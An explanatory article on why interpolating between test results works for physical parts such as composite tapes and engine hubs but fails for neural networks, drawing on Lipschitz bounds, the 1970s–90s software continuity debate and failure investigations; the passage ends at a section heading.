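# Interpolating between tests: why it works for physical parts and fails for neural networks

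## What a test says about conditions that were not tested

Test-based qualification means accepting a part or system for use because specimens passed tests at chosen conditions. Engineers qualify aircraft skins, pressure vessels and engine discs this way. They cannot test every load and temperature a part will meet in twenty years of service, so they test a few and infer the rest. Inferring behaviour between tested conditions is interpolation, and inferring it outside the tested range is extrapolation. Approvals generally guard against extrapolation by setting an operating envelope, the range of conditions in which operators may use the part.

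Interpolation has worked well for physical parts, with some expensive exceptions. It works badly for neural networks, the programs behind most current artificial intelligence. Computer scientists were already arguing about part of the reason in the 1970s, when they studied ordinary software. The argument is about whether behaviour can jump as conditions change, how steeply it can change, and whether it keeps moving in the same direction.

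### A bracket and its tests

In an invented example, a bracket moulded from reinforced plastic must hold a pump in place at any temperature between 0 and 100 °C. The engineers write a test matrix, a list of the conditions (load, temperature, moisture, defect size and so on) at which they will run tests. Here it has two entries, 0 °C and 100 °C. Before testing, they set the pass criterion that no specimen may break below 300 units of force. Then they pull specimens apart. If the specimens at both temperatures break at 312 units, the bracket has a margin of 12, which is the distance between the expected behaviour and the limit.

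Specimens vary in strength, so a single figure like 312 leaves out the spread. Engineers therefore use a basis value, a strength that a stated share of all specimens will exceed, at a stated confidence. For the common "B-basis", the share is 90% and the confidence 95%. For layers of fibre-reinforced plastic, the US Federal Aviation Administration report *Material Qualification and Equivalency* sets out test matrices that yield such values for several kinds of loading and several environments. Manufacturing can also change over time. NCAMP, a centre within the National Institute for Aviation Research in Kansas, describes an "equivalency" process for minor changes in a material or in how a factory makes it, in which engineers run new tests and compare the results statistically with the old ones.

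Aviation rules require proof of strength at each *critical* loading condition, rather than a test at every condition. According to the FAA's *AC 25.307-1* (2014), an advisory circular on proving the strength of large aeroplanes, that intent has not changed since the early 1940s. Somebody therefore has to argue, before any test, which conditions are the worst. The corresponding helicopter rule, *Proof of structure* in the eCFR (the online edition of US federal regulations), adds that the proof must account for the environment in which the structure will operate. It accepts calculation in place of tests only for kinds of structure for which experience has shown the method to be reliable.

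### Continuity, steepness and monotonic behaviour

Passing a set of tests does not by itself rule out a failure at conditions between them. The bracket held 312 at 0 °C and 312 at 100 °C. Those results are consistent with a strength curve that stays flat between the two temperatures, and also with one that drops to zero at 50 °C and then recovers. Rejecting the second curve requires knowledge about the material that the two tests did not supply. That knowledge can take different forms, which support quite different conclusions about untested conditions.

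Continuity is the weakest of these properties. A system is continuous if, for any tolerance on the output, however tight, any sufficiently small change of input keeps the output within it. This rules out jumps but doesn't specify how small the change must be. If the plastic lost 300 of its 312 units of strength between 50 °C and 50.001 °C, its strength curve could still be continuous, and tests at 0 and 100 °C would not reveal the sudden drop.

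A bound on steepness repairs this. The Lipschitz constant of a system, written L, is the largest ratio of change in output to change in input. If L is 0.2, then a change of one degree can move the strength by at most 0.2 units, anywhere in the range. Now let h be the distance between neighbouring tests. Any condition between two tests lies no farther than h/2 from the nearer one, so:

difference from the nearest test ≤ L · h/2

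For the bracket, with L = 0.2 and tests 100 degrees apart, the strength at any temperature between the tests differs from the nearest test result by at most 0.2 × 50 = 10 units. The margin is 12, so the strength stays at least 2 units above the limit. In general, a margin m allows tests to be up to 2m/L apart, which is 120 degrees here. For the plastic with the sudden ramp, L is 300,000, so tests can be at most 0.00008 degrees apart, and the engineers would need about 1.25 million tests to cover the range.

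L is hard to know. The slope between two test results is only a lower limit on L, since the curve may be steeper somewhere between them. Two equal results give a slope of zero even if the curve spikes between them. An upper limit has to come from other sources, such as the physics of the material, dense tests on similar materials, or decades of use without a failure of this kind, and it holds only where those sources apply. For example, a plastic that weakens gradually up to some temperature and softens quickly above it has a small L below that temperature and a large L above it.

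Monotonic behaviour, in which the output moves in only one direction as the input rises, allows a different inference, the one engineers use most for single loads. A bracket that holds a load holds any smaller one, so one test at the heaviest load covers every lighter load. This inference doesn't require a value for L, or even continuity. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra used a hammer as his example in a 1989 talk, which Denning (1989) printed in *Teaching Computing Science*. To find out whether a hammer suits a range of nails, we try it on the smallest and the largest, and if both go in we trust it for every size between.

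The property is easy to assume where it does not hold. A rotating shaft may pass tests at low and high speeds, where it runs quietly, yet shake itself apart at a speed in between that matches its natural frequency. Its vibration still varies continuously with speed, and with a bound on how steeply it varies, tests close enough together would reveal the problem.

### Counting the tests

The bracket had one variable. With temperature, moisture and load at five levels each, a full matrix has 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 entries, which is laborious but possible. With ten variables at five levels each, it has 9,765,625 entries.

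The error bound grows too, because a condition between grid points can differ from the nearest test in every variable at once, and the differences can add up. If each of the three variables has L = 0.2 and levels 100 apart, each contributes up to 10 units, for a total of 30, which exceeds the margin of 12. Bringing the total back down to 12 requires levels 40 apart, which over the same range means 11 levels per variable and 1,331 tests. Engineers rarely run that many tests, because they usually know which corner of the grid is the worst (hot, wet and fully loaded, say) and monotonic behaviour lets them test there.

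An image has far more variables than a bracket. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for image-recognition programs, has three brightness values per pixel, or 150,528 numbers in all. Testing each number at just two levels, dark and bright, gives 2^150,528 combinations, a number with about 45,000 digits. The usual estimate for the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80 digits. Testers also can't rely on a single worst case, such as the hot, wet condition for a bracket, because no one setting of the pixels is the hardest picture to recognise.

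### The older argument about software

The same difficulty arose with ordinary programs decades earlier. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), De Millo, Lipton and Perlis listed "the absence of continuity" among the obstacles to formal verification, the mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. David Parnas made the best-known statement of the problem in 1985. He had worked for years on software for military aircraft, and that June he resigned from a panel advising the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's missile-defence programme. In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985), he explained why he thought nobody could write trustworthy software for it.

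Parnas begins with analog systems, whose parts have infinitely many stable states and follow continuous functions over a broad operating range. Such a system can contain "no hidden surprises". Engineers who keep each component within its normal range, and test that it stays there, can rely on mathematics for the rest. Discrete systems have a finite number of states, and what happens between them does not matter. Before computers, they had so few states that engineers could test them all. Computer hardware has vastly more, but it consists mostly of many copies of small circuits, and engineers can test each circuit exhaustively. Software has an enormous number of states without this repetition, so neither method works on it, and Parnas did not expect better technology to change that.

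Parnas's explanation of continuity is a little loose mathematically. He described it as the rule that small changes in input always cause "correspondingly small changes in outputs", but that describes a modest Lipschitz constant. The output of a merely continuous system can still change sharply over a small range of inputs, as it does for the plastic with the ramp. This looseness is harmless for most engineers, because their materials usually respond gradually as well as continuously within the normal range, but it matters a great deal for neural networks.

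Dijkstra made the case against software more sharply. A typewriter types a Q or a W and never a mixture of the two, although the keys are neighbours. Changing a single bit in a program, the smallest possible change, can have the most drastic consequences. When someone challenged this claim, Dijkstra (1992) replied with a short proof in *Why "heavy-weight" bits are unavoidable*. If flipping any one bit in a store of n bits moved the stored value by at most 1, no two values could differ by more than n, because any pattern of bits turns into any other in at most n flips. But n bits can hold any number from 0 to 2^n − 1. Eight bits hold 0 to 255, a range much larger than 8, so some flips must move the value by more than 1. In the usual coding, the heaviest bit moves it by 128. Storing a number as the count of ones would limit every flip to a change of 1, but eight bits would then distinguish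 only nine values instead of 256.

The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), by a committee of the US National Academies, drew the contrast in almost the same terms. It argued that because physical phenomena are continuous, a few sample points support wide inferences, whereas limited testing of software can rarely give compelling evidence for all conditions. The committee wanted developers to state which properties a system must have, show how their tests bear on those properties, and use analysis to cover what the tests could not show.

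One objection is that people do test programs at a few points, and the programs mostly work. A square-root routine that is right for 10, 100 and 1,000 could in principle do anything at 101, but it is very probably right for the values in between. *Proving Programs Continuous*, a commentary in the computing journal *Communications of the ACM*, attributes this to programmers' preference for abstractions they can understand, which pushes programs towards continuity.

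The commentary introduces work by Swarat Chaudhuri, Sumit Gulwani and Roberto Lublinerman, who built a framework that can prove a program is continuous, even if it has loops, and showed that several standard programs are, including sorting. Sorting the list 40, 12, 31 gives 12, 31, 40. If each input changes by at most one, to 41, 11, 31, the result is 11, 31, 41, and no entry has moved by more than one. Sorting has a Lipschitz constant of 1, even though sorting programs are full of "if this, do that" branches. A program with a branch can still be continuous if both sides give the same result at the point where it switches between them. For example, the absolute value of a number switches between x and −x at zero, where the two are equal.

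Other standard programs have one output that changes continuously and another that jumps. For example, a route planner may choose between a 100 km road and a 100.1 km road. If roadworks add 0.2 km to the shorter road, the length of the best route rises by only 0.1 km, but the list of streets changes completely.

Chaudhuri and his colleagues measure the size of a change differently from Dijkstra, so their results do not contradict his. Dijkstra counted flipped bits in the machine. The continuity proofs use the numerical distance between inputs, which is closer to what a user means by a small change. *Abstract Lipschitz Continuity*, by Campion, Mastroeni and colleagues, extends the idea to differences in meaning. It bounds how much approximate descriptions of the outputs can differ when those of the inputs differ slightly. A claim that a program is continuous is therefore not very informative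 unless the reader knows which measure of distance it uses.

Continuity also tells us little about untested inputs unless we know how steep the curve can be. Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton, two of the three who had complained of missing continuity in 1979, pointed out in *Defining Software by Continuous, Smooth Functions* (1991) that a smooth function can always be fitted to a discrete program. A program with finitely many possible inputs is a finite set of points on a graph, and a smooth curve can run through any such set. For example, a lock that opens only for the code 7391 fits a smooth curve that is flat at zero except for a narrow bump at 7391. Tests at 0, 1000, 2000 and so on up to 9000 all find the lock shut, and knowing that the curve is smooth does not help find the bump. Hamlet, in *Continuity in Software Systems* (2002), examined what continuity does for the testing and certification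 of engineered products, and what might take its place for programs. The lock example shows that any substitute has to limit the steepness of the curve, or tests at a few points do not cover the others.

### In what sense a neural network is discontinuous

A neural network is a function from numbers to numbers with a very large set of adjustable constants, called weights. Each layer of the network multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products, and passes each sum through a simple fixed function, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero, before sending the results to the next layer. During training, an algorithm repeatedly compares the network's outputs on example data with the desired outputs and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Because nobody writes the resulting rule by hand, the reassurance about square roots, which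 rested on the habits of programmers, does not obviously carry over.

A classifier is a network that assigns an input, such as an image, to one of a fixed set of classes. Its last layer gives each class a score, and the class with the highest score is the answer. A language model is a network that receives text and gives the probability of each possible next token, where a token is a word or word fragment from a fixed vocabulary. A program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the network again, repeating these steps until the answer is complete.

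Such networks are usually continuous for numerical inputs, although writers often call them discontinuous. Each layer is a continuous function, and a chain of continuous functions is continuous. But the networks lack a small Lipschitz constant. If each of 20 layers can at most double a difference, the whole network can magnify it by up to 2^20, about a million. A real network may stay far below that limit, but Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that changes to a picture too slight for a person to notice could change a classifier's answer, so the real figures are not small either. The formula L · h/2 still holds for such a network, but it requires too many tests to be useful. With L at 1,000 and a margin of 12, tests could be no more than 0.024 apart along each of 150,528 directions.

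As with the route planner, however, the final choice of class does jump. The scores move continuously, but the winner changes all at once when one score overtakes another. This is not a defect in itself, because anything that sorts inputs into classes must switch somewhere, including a pass/fail gauge. The danger depends on how close the switch lies to inputs that have passed their tests, and that distance again depends on L. If one class leads its nearest rival by 12 points and no score can move by more than 0.2 per unit of input, the gap closes by at most 0.4 per unit, so the answer cannot change within 30 units in any direction. With L at 1,000, that distance shrinks to 0.006 units. Some methods of proof over whole regions of inputs start from this kind of arithmetic.

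Text is discrete in the stricter sense that Parnas and Dijkstra meant. No sentence lies halfway between "approve the loan" and "refuse the loan", so there is no interval for two tests to enclose. A language model does convert each token into a list of numbers, and the midpoint between two such lists can be calculated, but no user can type it. One can still measure the distance between texts by counting changed words, but, as with images, there are far too many possible inputs to test. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible 20-token texts has 94 digits.

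If the difference between inputs is measured by counting changed words, a small L would also be undesirable. "The patient is allergic to penicillin" and "the patient is not allergic to penicillin" differ by one word, but a good model must answer them very differently. Replacing "is allergic" with "has an allergy" in the first sentence changes more words but should leave the answer the same.

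## A carbon-fibre tape qualified in 2026: load, temperature and moisture

The invented bracket had one variable and a convenient value of L, but engineers who qualify a real material face several variables at once and aren't given L. One recent case that is fully public is TC1225, a carbon-fibre tape that Toray makes for aerospace use. The test statistics are in *Toray Cetex TC1225 (LM PAEK) T700GC 145 gsm 34% RC Unsized Fiber* (Castillo, 2026), which NCAMP released for general distribution that February.

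The tape is a quarter of an inch wide, with carbon fibres running lengthwise through a plastic called LM PAEK. This is a thermoplastic, so it softens when heated and can melt again, whereas an epoxy sets permanently. A layer of tape is very strong along its fibres and weak across them, so designers stack layers at different angles into a laminate. In a cross-ply laminate, half the layers run along the load and half run across it.

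### Five conditions and three lots

Engineers in Kansas broke specimens at −65, 70, 275 and 400°F (−54, 21, 135 and 204°C). They also tested "wet" specimens, which had absorbed moisture, at 275°F. They varied the load by using sixteen kinds of test, including pulling, squeezing and shearing, some of them on plates with holes.

The matrix is not a full grid. At −65, 70 and 275°F the engineers used specimens from three lots of tape. At 400°F and in the wet condition they used one lot, with only six to eight specimens in most tests. These are some of the average strengths, in thousands of pounds per square inch (ksi, about 6.9 megapascals each):

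| Condition | Cross-ply, compression | Along the fibres, tension | Shear stress at first yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| −65°F | 125.0 | 385.9 | 7.80 |
| 70°F | 113.5 | 393.9 | 6.32 |
| 275°F | 88.4 | 379.6 | 2.99 |
| 275°F, wet | 86.1 | 371.5 | 2.31 |
| 400°F | 25.4 | 306.1 | 0.90 |

The three lots resemble each other more than future production will. Their fibres date from January 2023, January 2024 and April 2024, but the supplier made all three lots of plastic within about two weeks in March 2023. Castillo warns more generally that materials for a qualification often come from a short period, so their strengths vary less than those of tape made over many years. Time of manufacture is therefore another variable, and the matrix covers only a small part of its range.

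### From averages to B-basis values

The B-basis value (90% of specimens, 95% confidence) comes from a short formula:

basis value = average − k · S

S is the standard deviation of the specimens' strengths, which measures their spread, and k is a factor that depends on the number of specimens. If strengths follow a normal distribution, 90% of them lie above the average minus 1.28 standard deviations, so an engineer who knew the true average and standard deviation would use k = 1.28. With 20 specimens, both figures are uncertain, and the 95% confidence requirement raises k to about 1.93.

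The 20 specimens tested in cross-ply compression at 70°F have an average of 113.5 ksi and a standard deviation of 4.74 ksi. Taken alone, they give 113.5 − 1.93 × 4.74, or about 104.4 ksi. Castillo instead pools them with the 18 specimens at −65°F and the 21 at 275°F, keeping a separate average for each temperature but using all 59 specimens to estimate the spread. The published values match a single standard deviation of 5.13 ksi, and the larger sample lowers k from 1.93 to 1.74. The result at 70°F is 113.5 − 1.74 × 5.13, or about 104.6 ksi.

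Pooling hardly matters at 70°F, but at −65°F, where the specimens varied more, it raises the value by about 3 ksi, from 112.8 to 115.9. This gain depends on the assumption that strength varies about as much among cold specimens as among warm ones. Before pooling, Castillo checks that the lots agree with each other, that the data fit a normal distribution reasonably well, and that the spreads at the different temperatures are similar. The data for tension across the fibres failed the last check when Castillo tried to pool all three temperatures.

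Castillo then widens the spread to allow for future production. The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation as a share of the average. If it is below 4%, she sets it to 6%; if it is between 4% and 8%, she halves it and adds 4 percentage points; if it is above 8%, she leaves it alone. The cross-ply specimens at 70°F have a coefficient of 4.2%, which becomes 6.1%. The adjustment lowers the recommended B-basis values to 112.8, 101.5 and 76.4 ksi at the three temperatures. Manufacturers may return to the measured spread after testing roughly 8 to 15 production batches.

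US rules set the required level according to what happens if a part breaks. *Material Qualification and Equivalency for Polymer Matrix Composite Material Systems* (Tomblin, Ng and Raju, 2001) reprints the rule then in force for small aeroplanes, which required the 90% level where other members could take over the load and the 99% level where a single member carried it.

A basis value also has a theoretical weakness, because another set of specimens would give a slightly different number. *Cutting the Double Loop* (2018), a paper on optimising structures, therefore treats the basis value as a random quantity. It argues that a designer who receives only that number cannot work out how likely the finished structure is to fail because of variation in the material. The criticism applies less to TC1225, since Castillo also prints the averages and standard deviations.

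### When a value disagrees with its neighbours

Castillo recommends a value from the formulas only if the data include at least 18 specimens from three lots. Otherwise the value is an "estimate", which manufacturers may not use for certification without specific permission. The requirement rules out all values at 400°F and all values for wet specimens.

Castillo withholds a basis value if the data look questionable, for example if the basis values at −65, 70 and 275°F follow a different trend from the averages. This happens in tension along the fibres, where the averages rise from 385.9 at −65°F to 393.9 at 70°F and then fall to 379.6 at 275°F, while the calculated basis values fall from 342.9 to 283.9 and then rise to 320.8. It is hard to think of a physical reason why the average specimen should be strongest at 70°F while the weakest tenth is weaker there than at either of the other temperatures.

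The likelier cause is the calculation. At 70°F the three lots differed too much for Castillo to treat their 23 specimens as one group, so she used analysis of variance, which treats specimens from the same lot as largely repeating each other. With only three lots, this is almost like having three data points, and k becomes very large. If the lots had been similar enough to combine, the ordinary formula would have given about 344 ksi. In a bending test across the fibres, where the average was 21.9 ksi, the same method gives a B-basis estimate of 4.6 ksi and an estimate of zero at the 99% level.

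Castillo's stated reason for withholding the fibre tension value is the small number of lots, not the trend. But the trend rule would catch similar cases that pass the other checks. The rule works only if strength changes gradually with temperature, so that the results at −65 and 275°F are evidence about strength at 70°F. It can't detect a dip at 180°F, where there are no tests.

### Predicting one test from the others

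The cross-ply compression averages can be used to check interpolation, because the engineers tested at 70°F as well as at −65°F and 275°F. If they had skipped 70°F, we could have estimated its average from a straight line between the other two. The average falls by 36.6 ksi over those 340 degrees, or 0.108 ksi per degree. At 70°F, 135 degrees above the cold end, the line gives 125.0 − 14.5 = 110.5 ksi. The measured average was 113.5 ksi, so the estimate is about 3% low, and the error is smaller than the standard deviation among the specimens.

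Suppose the engineers had stopped testing at 275°F and wanted to know the strength at 400°F. The line through the results at 70 and 275°F falls by 0.122 ksi per degree, so extending it another 125 degrees lowers the strength from 88.4 ksi to about 73 ksi. The specimens averaged 25.4 ksi at 400°F, so the prediction is almost three times the measured strength, and a part designed for half the predicted load would have broken.

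The shape of the curve explains why the first error was on the safe side and the second was not. The tape loses strength faster as it gets hotter: 0.085 ksi per degree from −65 to 70°F, 0.122 from 70 to 275°F, and 0.504 from 275 to 400°F. A straight line between two points on such a curve lies below it, so interpolation underestimates the strength. Beyond those points the line lies above the curve, so extrapolation overestimates the strength. The Department of Defense's *Composite Materials Handbook* (2002), the predecessor of the present industry handbook CMH-17, likewise says that linear interpolation gives conservative estimates of a material's properties at the temperatures of a particular application.

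Not every property of TC1225 falls faster as temperature rises. In a test that pulls on a plate with a fastener in a hole, the average strengths for one common stack of layers are 83.8, 76.7 and 75.1 ksi at −65, 70 and 275°F. Most of the loss occurs between −65 and 70°F, so a straight line from −65 to 275°F predicts 80.3 ksi at 70°F, nearly 5% too high. Interpolating the B-basis values the same way gives 72.0 ksi, while the recommended value is 68.4 ksi. Interpolation therefore tends to be conservative but is not always, and the size of the exceptions, a few per cent in this data, matters as much as their direction.

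An engineer with tests only at 275 and 400°F would be in a worse position. The line between them gives about 56 ksi at 340°F, but no test supports that number. Strength can't keep falling at the same rate, so the curve must flatten somewhere above 275°F. If most of the loss occurs in the first 40 degrees or so, the strength at 340°F might be close to 25 ksi. On a curve that drops and then flattens, an interpolated value can be too high or too low, and L in the bound L · h/2 would have to be at least as large as the steepest slope in the drop.

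### Where the plastic softens

The glass transition causes the drop. Below the glass transition temperature, the long molecules in the disordered parts of a plastic are locked in place and the material is hard. Above it, they can move past each other, and the material becomes rubbery well before it melts. Castillo gives the glass transition temperature of TC1225 as 291.2°F for specimens without added moisture and 271.5°F for wet ones. A second method gave 292.7°F for the dry specimens. The plastic melts at 590.6°F, so the specimens at 400°F were still solid.

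Carbon fibres are so thin that they buckle sideways in compression unless the plastic holds them straight, so a cross-ply gets weaker in compression when the plastic softens. Tension pulls the fibres straight, so tensile strength along the fibres depends much less on the plastic. In the table, tensile strength at 400°F is 78% of its room-temperature value, while cross-ply compressive strength is 22%.

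An engineer who monitored stiffness along the load would have had no warning of this loss of strength. The cross-ply's stiffness in compression was 9.43 million psi at 70°F and 9.77 million at 400°F, while its strength fell by more than three-quarters. Stiffness in shear, which depends mostly on the plastic, fell from 0.616 to 0.063 million psi.

Engineers therefore use more than the three averages to justify a straight line between −65 and 275°F. Dynamic mechanical analysis, which gave the figures of 291.2 and 271.5°F, flexes a small specimen while heating it steadily and records its stiffness throughout. Differential scanning calorimetry, which gave 292.7°F, records how much heat a specimen takes in as it warms. Strength tests sample a few temperatures, but these scans pass through all of them, so they would probably reveal a second softening between room temperature and 275°F. The scans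 locate the steep part of the curve but don't measure strength, so engineers still have to break specimens.

In other composites, according to the Department of Defense, the properties that depend on the plastic generally decline with heat and moisture, and decline faster as the temperature rises, until a temperature at which dramatic losses begin. Carbon fibres themselves change little over this range. Drawing a straight line between test results therefore depends on knowing which material carries the load and at what temperature it softens. It also depends on the factory making the tape the same way each time, so Castillo tells aircraft companies to assume that the data do not apply to tape bought outside NCAMP's material specification.

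### The material operational limit

The Department of Defense handbook uses this knowledge to define a material operational limit, the highest temperature at which a composite may operate. The limit is chosen so that a slight rise in temperature cannot cause a large loss of strength or stiffness, and so that heat causes no irreversible change. One common method is to subtract a margin, usually 50°F for epoxies, from the glass transition temperature.

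There is no fixed criterion, however. The transition spreads over a range of temperatures, and the measured value depends on the method. The handbook therefore recommends checking the limit by testing a property that depends on the plastic, such as the compression strength of a plate with a hole, at four or five temperatures. If strength starts to drop sharply at a temperature below the proposed limit, engineers lower the limit. If strength holds up at temperatures well above the limit, they may argue for a smaller margin.

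TC1225 is not an epoxy, but for a sense of scale, subtracting the 50°F epoxy margin from its wet transition temperature gives 221.5°F, well below the 275°F tests. At 275°F the wet specimens were 3.5°F above their measured transition, yet cross-ply compression was only 2.6% below the dry result. Shear yield stress was 23% lower and shear stiffness 28% lower. These wet results come from one lot and a handful of specimens, but they suggest that properties decline gradually around the transition temperature and at different rates, which is a good reason for a margin.

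Much of an aeroplane stays well within the temperature limit. Abbott Aerospace's *Analysis And Design Of Composite And Metallic Flight Vehicle Structures*, a design manual, gives −65°F as the accepted cold limit in operation and 180°F as the default hot temperature for structures in most paint colours, though not dark ones. At 180°F, a line between the cross-ply averages at 70 and 275°F gives 100.0 ksi, and a line between the recommended B-basis values gives 88.0 ksi. Both test temperatures are below the dry glass transition, so the resin is still hard at each. The handbook's scheme puts the hottest test at the operational limit, so a designer who stays within that limit never has to extrapolate.

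Engineers treat moisture similarly. Plastics absorb water from humid air over weeks or months, and the water lowers their glass transition temperature. The Department of Defense recommends testing for the worst case, and 85% relative humidity is a reasonable upper bound for aircraft. The department's chapter on testing, *Guidelines for Property Testing of Composites*, rejects fixed soaking times because thick specimens take longer to absorb water than thin ones. It recommends instead exposing specimens until their moisture content is nearly uniform, so that a part in service is never wetter than the specimens were.

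Even then, a specimen can dry out during a hot test. The Department of Defense handbook describes carbon-epoxy specimens that went into a test at 350°F with 1.25% moisture and had only 0.75% when they broke about nine minutes later. The measured strength was therefore that of a drier material than the test plan specified, and the handbook calls for laboratories to report the moisture content at failure. Heat and moisture can also cause a failure that strength tests are not designed to detect. Above the boiling point of water, moisture trapped in small voids turns to steam, and the pressure can split the layers apart with no mechanical load. Engineers find the conditions where this starts with separate tests, heating panels of different moisture contents until blisters appear.

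### From coupons to whole structures

Small flat specimens, called coupons, include few of the joints, holes and curved panels found in a wing. *Building Block Approach for Composite Structures*, a chapter in the same handbook series, explains that engineers combine testing with calculation because testing every shape at every load, temperature and moisture level would cost far too much, and calculation alone usually doesn't predict the results well enough. They run many cheap tests on simple pieces and fewer on larger ones, and at each level they predict the result before they test.

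According to *Guidelines for Property Testing of Composites*, engineers start with basis values from coupons. They then pick the critical areas of the structure, decide how each is most likely to fail, and choose the temperature and moisture that bring on that failure. Next they test pieces that each isolate one kind of failure under one kind of load, then more complicated pieces in which several kinds of failure compete, and finally large components under static and repeated loads. At each step they compare the result with the prediction and, if the prediction is wrong, correct the model or the allowable strength.

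Engineers can infer some properties at each level from the level below, but must measure the rest. They can also infer a layer's properties from a laminate. Castillo calculated the compressive strength of a single layer of TC1225, 210.8 ksi at 70°F, from the cross-ply result, using a factor based on the layers' stiffnesses, instead of testing single-direction specimens directly. A cross-ply is easier to test well.

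The tape's data for laminates with and without holes show why calculation needs support from tests. One common laminate has a quarter of its layers along the load, half at 45 degrees and a quarter across. At room temperature it withstands 86.3 ksi in compression, but only 48.5 ksi with an open hole, a loss of 44%. The basis value for the plain laminate would be dangerously high for a panel with empty bolt holes. NCAMP tested three laminates with different mixes of angles, and Castillo notes that a project may need further tests if it uses other layers, environments or loads.

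Heating and moistening an entire wing is usually impractical, so engineers test the full structure at room temperature and account for heat and moisture with a factor inferred from smaller tests. In compression with an open hole, the laminate above averaged 48.5 ksi at 70°F and 34.3 ksi at 275°F wet, a ratio of 1.41. If that hot, wet condition governed a panel, a room-temperature test would need 1.41 times the load to be equally severe.

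But heat and moisture reduce the tensile strength of the same laminate with the same hole by only 8%, from 72.3 to 66.3 ksi. A part of the wing in tension would therefore carry about 1.3 times the appropriate load in the test, and might break although it would survive in service. Engineers can avoid this by testing at the ordinary load and applying the factor to their calculated margins instead, but this relies more on the calculation. Either way, the result for the hot, wet wing depends on the coupons having failed in the same way as the panel would.

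## A jet-engine hub that broke before its certified life: defects and a missing variable

The test matrix for the carbon-fibre tape covered temperature, moisture and load. For metal parts that go through thousands of load cycles, defect size matters too. A scratch or a hard speck in the metal can start a crack, which grows slightly with each cycle until the part breaks. Engineers can usually interpolate this process well because a short formula relates the size of a crack to the part's remaining life.

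### How long a crack takes to grow

The formula is the Paris law, named after the engineer Paul Paris, who proposed it in the early 1960s:

da/dN = C · (ΔK)^m, where ΔK = Y · Δσ · √(πa)

Here a is the crack length and N is the number of load cycles, so da/dN is the crack growth per cycle. Δσ is the stress range, the difference between the highest and lowest stress in a cycle. ΔK, the stress intensity range, measures how much the stress around the crack tip varies during a cycle. Y corrects for the shapes of the part and the crack. Engineers find the constants C and m by growing cracks in specimens of the material.

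Suppose that Δσ is 100 MPa, Y is 1, m is 3 and C is 10⁻¹⁰ (with growth in metres per cycle and ΔK in MPa√m), and that the part breaks when the crack reaches 25 mm. A 1 mm crack has a ΔK of 5.6 MPa√m and grows by about 0.018 thousandths of a millimetre per cycle. A 25 mm crack grows 125 times as fast. Adding up the cycles from a starting length a₀ to a final length a₁ gives:

N = 2 / (C · Δσ³ · π^1.5) · (1/√a₀ − 1/√a₁)

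With lengths in metres, the first factor is about 3,592, and the formula gives these lives:

| Starting crack | Cycles to reach 25 mm |
|---|---|
| 1.0 mm | 90,900 |
| 1.1 mm | 85,600 |
| 1.5 mm | 70,000 |
| 2.0 mm | 57,600 |

A 10% larger defect therefore shortens the life by about 6%. The formula also gives a bound on steepness, which is usually hard to get. For cracks of 1 mm or more, the life changes by at most L = 56,800 cycles per millimetre of starting length. If engineers test at 1.0 and 1.1 mm, a gap of h = 0.1 mm, then any crack between those sizes will have a life within L · h/2 = 2,840 cycles, or about 3%, of the result at the nearer size.

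A straight line between the results at 1.0 and 2.0 mm is less accurate. It predicts 74,250 cycles for a 1.5 mm crack, which is 6% too many, because the curve falls quickly at first and then flattens. But a part with a longer crack never lasts longer than one with a shorter crack under the same loads, so the result at 2.0 mm is a safe figure for every smaller crack.

A 10% larger stress range cuts the life by 25%. Cracks about the size of the metal's grains (the small crystals that make it up) can grow faster than the law predicts.

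### Inspection intervals

Inspectors cannot find every crack, so engineers assume that a part contains the largest crack an inspection might miss. If inspectors can reliably find cracks of 2 mm, a part with a crack just under that size may stay in service with about 57,600 cycles left. Inspecting every 19,200 cycles, a third of that life, gives inspectors two more chances to find the crack before the part breaks.

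"Reliably" usually means 90% detection at 95% confidence. To test this, inspectors examine specimens that have cracks of known sizes, but they aren't told where the cracks are. Suppose they find all 29 cracks that are 2 mm long. If their true detection rate were only 90%, they would find all 29 less than 5% of the time (0.9^29 is 0.047), which gives 95% confidence that the rate is at least 90%. This statement has the same form as a B-basis value, with cracks in place of specimens.

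Engineers want several inspections because a single one misses the other 10% of such cracks. Two inspections would together miss 1% if the misses were independent, but they often aren't, because a crack in an awkward corner is hard to see every time. The 10% figure also applies only to the kind of crack in the trial, and a method that finds surface cracks well may miss one inside the metal.

The FAA's *Airworthiness Standards; Aircraft Engine Standards for Engine Life-Limited Parts* (2007) limits a rotor's life to the minimum number of flight cycles needed to start a crack about 0.030 inches (0.76 mm) long. Airlines must retire the part at that limit, even if no one has found a crack. The FAA's background to the rule includes fatal accidents caused by manufacturing defects in engine discs, such as the 1989 DC-10 crash at Sioux City. In that case, the defect formed when the manufacturer melted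 the titanium.

### Air France flight 66

On 30 September 2017, an Airbus A380 was climbing over Greenland on its way from Paris to Los Angeles when the fan hub of its right outer engine broke into at least three pieces. The hub is the titanium forging that holds the 24 fan blades at the front of the engine. Two fragments flew out, and the front of the engine fell away. The crew landed at Goose Bay in Canada about two hours later. According to BEA's *Accident to the AIRBUS A380-861 equipped with Engine Alliance GP7270 engines* (2020), the final report of the French accident investigators, the hub had flown 3,534 flight cycles of a certified life of 15,000.

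The piece where the fracture began was missing at first, so Pratt & Whitney, which had designed and made the hub for Engine Alliance, its joint venture with General Electric, calculated how large a defect would have had to be to break the hub in 3,500 flight cycles. Just below the floor of a blade slot, it would have had to measure at least 0.91 mm. Based on FAA statistics, the chance of such a defect was 1 in 10,400. On the front face, where stresses are higher, a crack 0.38 mm deep would have been enough. Inspectors then found dents and scratches up to 0.36 mm deep on the front faces of other hubs, probably from tools, and tool damage became the leading theory.

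In mid-2019, 21 months after the accident, a search team dug a large fragment of the hub out of the Greenland ice. It showed that the theory was wrong, because the crack had started 1.4 mm below the floor of a blade slot, away from any tool marks, in metal that met Pratt & Whitney's requirements.

A growing fatigue crack leaves fine ridges called striations, and on a rotor each ridge usually corresponds to one flight. The spacing between ridges therefore gives da/dN directly, and here it ranged from 0.25 to 2.5 thousandths of a millimetre. Pratt & Whitney counted about 1,650 flights of growth, which leaves about 1,880 flights for the crack to start. The certified method had predicted that it would take 38,500 cycles, about twenty times as long, for even one hub in a thousand to develop a crack 0.79 mm long at that spot.

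### Damage from holding a load

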